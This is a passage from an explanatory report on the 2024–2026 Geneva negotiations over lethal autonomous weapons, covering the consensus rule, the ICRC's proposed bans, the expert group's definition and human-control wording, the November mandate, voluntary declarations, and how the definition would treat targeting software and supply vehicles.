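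It may also be hard to establish who is responsible for a mistake. *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, by Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, lists the division of responsibility between countries as one of the challenges for AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States. Suppose an American company trained the detector, a British analyst accepted its label of "launcher" and an Australian officer approved the strike, but the target was a water tanker. Each country could investigate its own part and find that its people had reasonably relied on the others. Before an operation, the allies would need to agree on who investigates the whole sequence, and to keep the logs where that investigator can read them.

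Allies can share uncrewed supply vehicles more easily than targeting systems. If a British supervisor watches an American boat on its way to an Australian port, the three countries can adopt the lowest speed limit and the most cautious lost-link setting that any of them requires, though the delivery may take a few hours longer. Adopting the strictest ally's checks for targeting could mean missing the chance to strike a launcher that is about to fire, so the other allies have a much stronger reason to refuse.

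## International negotiations on human control of weapons

British, Australian and American officers can approve the same strike under different national standards. Since 2014 diplomats in Geneva have discussed whether the world needs common rules, but only for weapons that attack without human intervention. In November 2026 governments gave themselves two more years to write an agreement on such weapons, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

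### A convention that works by consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Most of its restrictions are in separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each state chooses which protocols to join. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want a new protocol.

The members decide by consensus, so one formal objection defeats a proposal. A government that dislikes a protocol could stay out of it, but it can also stop the other 127 members from negotiating one within the convention. It has a reason to do so, because a treaty that most countries have joined puts pressure on those outside it, especially if their allies have joined it.

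The rule also keeps the major military powers in the negotiations. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia called the convention the best possible platform and said that discussing the issue elsewhere would be counterproductive, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Britain called the convention "uniquely suited" to the work. A text is more likely to affect how Russia and the United States fight if they have accepted it.

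Governments negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 outside the convention, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither. Anews reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots has suggested the UN General Assembly as a forum for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The Assembly can decide by vote, so no single country could block the start of negotiations there, though countries could still refuse to sign the result.

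### What the Red Cross wants to ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and to restrict the rest. In a working paper for the final expert session, the ICRC (2026) also proposed limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature".

A rocket launcher is a military objective by nature because it has no civilian use, while a farmer's truck becomes one only when fighters use it for military purposes, such as carrying shells. Under the ICRC's rule, a drone could search for the launcher by itself, but a person would have to decide whether to attack the truck. This limit suits detection software, which is best at recognising objects by their appearance.

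People are harder to classify by appearance. A soldier who surrenders, or is too badly wounded to fight, gains legal protection immediately, although the uniform looks the same on video. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds. In August 2026 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called autonomous targeting systems morally repugnant in a joint appeal with the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom.

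These rules would not protect people from every autonomous weapon. A drone that attacks a launcher will probably kill its crew, and one that mistakes a water tanker for a launcher may kill the driver. The ban on targeting people does not limit how often a weapon makes mistakes, so the ICRC also wants the ban on unpredictable weapons. That ban would need some test of how reliable a detector is in the place where an army plans to use it.

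### The argument over a treaty

Austria, one of the most active supporters of a treaty, told the September meeting that people must always remain in control of autonomous weapons. It also warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine international law. This worry is reasonable because national definitions already differ.

Other supporters see a gap in accountability. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert talks, said that some states want new rules because existing law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines (Al-Monitor, 2026). An officer can still be responsible under that law for a machine's attack, but wrongdoing may be hard to prove if the officer could not have foreseen which vehicle the machine would hit.

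Campaigners also argue that time is short. Before the November conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. They fear that armed forces will be using these weapons routinely before any rules exist (Human Rights Watch, 2026). If that happens, governments would have to give up equipment they had already bought and trained with, which is usually harder than agreeing not to buy it.

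The United States and Russia oppose a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Both argue that existing law is sufficient and favour national guidelines over binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The Russian delegate said in September that he saw no convincing case for preventive bans and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but says each state should decide what form that control takes.

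Both sides agree that the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether its general rules are enough. For a drone that attacks any launcher within ten square kilometres, for example, existing law requires a commander to take feasible precautions but doesn't set a maximum area or flight time. Russia would leave those limits to each government. A treaty could set common limits, though a single limit is unlikely to suit every kind of terrain.

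Autonomous weapons could plausibly reduce harm in some uses. A drone that recognises launchers better than a frightened crew would make fewer mistakes. But armed forces haven't published error rates showing that drones do better, and the ICRC's proposal would still allow such a drone if its effects were predictable enough. A stronger practical objection to a treaty is that inspectors would find it difficult to verify compliance. Drones with identical hardware can run different software, and an inspector can't tell from the outside whether a drone waits for approval before it attacks.

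### What the experts agreed in September

The group of governmental experts spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. Early on 5 September, its members adopted a report, dated 4 September, that contains a non-binding "set of elements" for a possible agreement. The elements cover the definition of an autonomous weapon, the law that applies to it, human control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability.

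The draft definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. According to InfoCom, the final definition includes the same three functions and also covers several weapons working together, such as a swarm.

According to an automatic UN transcript, In den Bosch recorded hours before the adoption that the group understood the definition to depend on what a system can do, not what it was designed for. A drone that can attack by itself would therefore count even if its operator approves every strike. Under the American directive, the test is instead whether a mode of operation is *intended* to be autonomous, so the same drone might not count.

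In den Bosch also explained an exception for weapons that attack only a "specific group of targets" that people have chosen, such as a particular formation. The Pentagon distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons in almost the same way. The exception doesn't specify what a swarm may do if the formation scatters.

In March the draft required "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to Al-Monitor. By September the phrase had become "control and human judgment". The change could matter because "human" no longer clearly describes "control". According to a UN transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that people exercise the control. Neither phrase includes the word "meaningful", which campaigners had promoted since 2013.

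In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the elements require control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and specify how people exercise them. Before joining the consensus, Türkiye stated for the record that it interprets the text as not requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said the text allows autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission limits that a person has authorised. On that reading, a commander could satisfy the requirement before launching a drone.

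Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the group's 2023 report listed practical ways for armed forces to keep a weapon within the law: limiting the types of target, the duration of an operation and the area it covers, and giving operators appropriate training. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) contains the transcript in which In den Bosch said on 3 September that part of the new draft's section on human control was essentially in line with the 2023 wording.

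For the drone that hunts launchers, these measures would mean programming it to ignore other vehicles, giving it an end time and drawing a boundary around its search area. An operator would also have to learn where its detector fails. But neither the 2023 list nor In den Bosch's summary of the new elements gives numbers, so half an hour over ten square kilometres and two days over a whole province would both count as limits.

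Delegates argued about whether the text should require weapons to be "predictable" and "explainable". In another United Nations transcript, one delegation pointed out that these words have separate technical meanings, and said a weapon should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment. In den Bosch also changed a requirement that people understand a weapon to a requirement that its use and effects *can* be understood, because he thought understanding was difficult to guarantee.

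An army could meet the weaker requirement by issuing a good manual, even if its operators never read it. By contrast, the accounts of meaningful human control by Article 36 and by Horowitz and Scharre require the operator to have the information when deciding to attack.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that delegates removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability from the final version of the text. The final version also leaves out ethical considerations and the design and development of weapons, and refers only to international humanitarian law instead of all international law. Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening to certain states, including Russia and the United States. Reuters reported that the United States wanted more flexibility in the wording on human judgment.

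In den Bosch had already dropped a paragraph on manufacturing and related issues. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, but "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss but kept supporting the text.

Removing the reliability and traceability requirements weakens human control, which depends on someone having measured the weapon's error rate. States could restore them in a later agreement, and In den Bosch called the outcome a step in a longer process. He also called it "a monumental result", which seems overstated for a text that creates no new obligations. The text's main achievement is a definition that the United States, Russia and China did not block.

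### A two-year mandate in November

In October, 163 states supported a resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The resolution called on states to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to the ICRC's summary in Anews. The General Assembly had adopted earlier resolutions on these weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Such resolutions carry political weight but don't bind governments, and a majority vote in the General Assembly can't override a state's objection in the Geneva talks.

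Fewer states support a binding treaty, though their number grew quickly. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 voting members, a majority. At the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 supporters of a treaty. A government can vote for negotiating "an instrument" and still prefer a non-binding one, which probably explains part of the difference between 95 and 163.

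The Seventh Review Conference ran from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, citing *The Guardian*, reports that Russia drew out the talks and that the United States also refused to support binding rules. Ukraine, which is fighting Russia with increasingly autonomous drones, was among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one. Procedural disagreements also prevented the members from reviewing the convention as they usually do.

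The members gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. The group is to continue developing an instrument on how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and in 2028 it is to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, with a binding protocol as one option. Guterres had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding agreement is "still open". The ICRC called the conference a missed opportunity. Both are fair. The experts' previous mandate covered only elements of a possible instrument, and their new one is to develop the instrument itself. But as long as the convention works by consensus, Russia or the United States can object to a binding form in 2028, as they did to treaty negotiations in 2026. Even if nobody objects, the members would have to adopt the protocol, and each government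 would then decide whether to join.

Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the outstanding issues. Two more years of talks could still be useful if the experts turn "limits" into rules an officer can apply, such as a duty to set a search area small enough to check for civilians beforehand. If they spend the time debating whether to write "human control" or just "control", supporters of a treaty will have a stronger case for moving the negotiations to the General Assembly.

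### Voluntary commitments

Alongside the Geneva talks, governments have made non-binding promises about military AI in general. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, including Britain, France and Australia, but not Russia or China.

The declaration covers military AI beyond weapons, including decision-support tools and software that combines intelligence data. It calls on states to have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences, test systems for well-defined purposes, and keep the ability to switch them off. It also calls for training to teach users a system's limits and reduce automation bias. If governments provide this training, it would help analysts who check the boxes that software draws on drone video.

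The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024, this time without China. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed it, but the United States and China did not.

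Voluntary texts are quicker to write than treaties and can cover software that governments would never let a treaty restrict, but a government can ignore them with few consequences. The United States endorsed its own declaration and later cut much of the Pentagon staff who worked on reducing civilian harm. The declaration has no inspectors or court to judge whether those cuts broke any promise.

### Targeting software and supply trucks

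The definition from September leaves out most of the systems that armed forces use to search drone video and deliver supplies. If the final text matches In den Bosch's explanation, it would apply roughly as follows:

| System | Is it an autonomous weapon under the definition? |
|---|---|
| Drone that attacks any launcher it finds in an area | Yes |
| The same drone with an operator who approves every strike | Yes, if it is still capable of attacking without approval |
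| Rocket fired at a launcher that software found and an officer approved | No, because the officer intervened |
| Targeting software linked to a gun that fires unless somebody stops it | Probably, because nobody has to intervene |
| Driverless supply truck | No, because it has no weapon |
| Supply boat with a gun that selects and shoots down drones by itself | Probably, because of the gun |

Under the proposed rules, as under the American directive, the rocket does not count as an autonomous weapon if a person approves the strike, even hurriedly. The rules would therefore not cover the reported reviews of Lavender's targets in Gaza or the approvals that led to the strike on the school at Minab, although the law of armed conflict applies to both. A narrow treaty could even encourage armies to have an officer press "accept" before the weapon fires, because that might be enough to avoid the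 treaty's restrictions.

Diplomats have begun to discuss uses of military AI other than these weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked governments for their views on military AI, with a specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. The ICRC responded that tools used in decisions on force should support human judgment, not replace it. During the September session in Geneva, the peace group PEACEMOMO and the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, a German political foundation, held an event on human control and "Military AI Beyond Weapons", according to the programme from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026).

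A separate agreement could cover targeting software by setting duties for anyone who uses it to prepare attacks. It might require armies to test the software where they plan to use it, give reviewers a source of information other than its output, and record what each reviewer checked. Alternatively, the weapons agreement could define human intervention to include a real judgment about the target. An officer who accepts every recommendation without checking them would then not have intervened, and the software and the rocket together might count as an autonomous weapon.

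The second proposal is neater, but under it the same rocket battery could count as an autonomous weapon one day and an ordinary one the next, depending on how carefully an officer behaved. A separate agreement would avoid this problem, but it would have to define which tools it covers, because few governments would accept international rules for every map and database that contributes to an attack. It could cover only software that nominates or ranks targets, but the school at Minab was probably put on the target list because of an old database entry, which such an agreement might not cover.

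Secrecy is another obstacle. To check whether reviewers use independent sources, outsiders would need to see some of the intelligence, which armed forces rarely share even with allies. In September, Türkiye insisted that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data. Governments could instead promise to keep the records and have their own courts or inspectors examine them, as they already do with much of the law of war. This would be weaker than international inspection, but armies also need the records to investigate their own mistakes properly.

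Wider rules could also delay the weapons talks, which took three years to produce a non-binding definition. Governments that use targeting software every day have more to lose from restrictions on it than from restrictions on weapons they have barely begun to field. They can argue, with some reason, that the same software can warn a commander about a school or hospital. Rules on testing and review would still allow that use, unlike a ban on AI in targeting.

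There is much less reason to put driverless supply trucks in a weapons treaty. They don't attack anyone, and national safety rules are better suited to deciding what a truck should do when it loses its radio link. A treaty would most likely apply to supply vehicles that armies arm later. A supply boat, for example, would probably meet the definition only once it was fitted with an automatic gun, long after engineers had designed its software. The passages that delegates cut include references to design and development, which would have been useful here.
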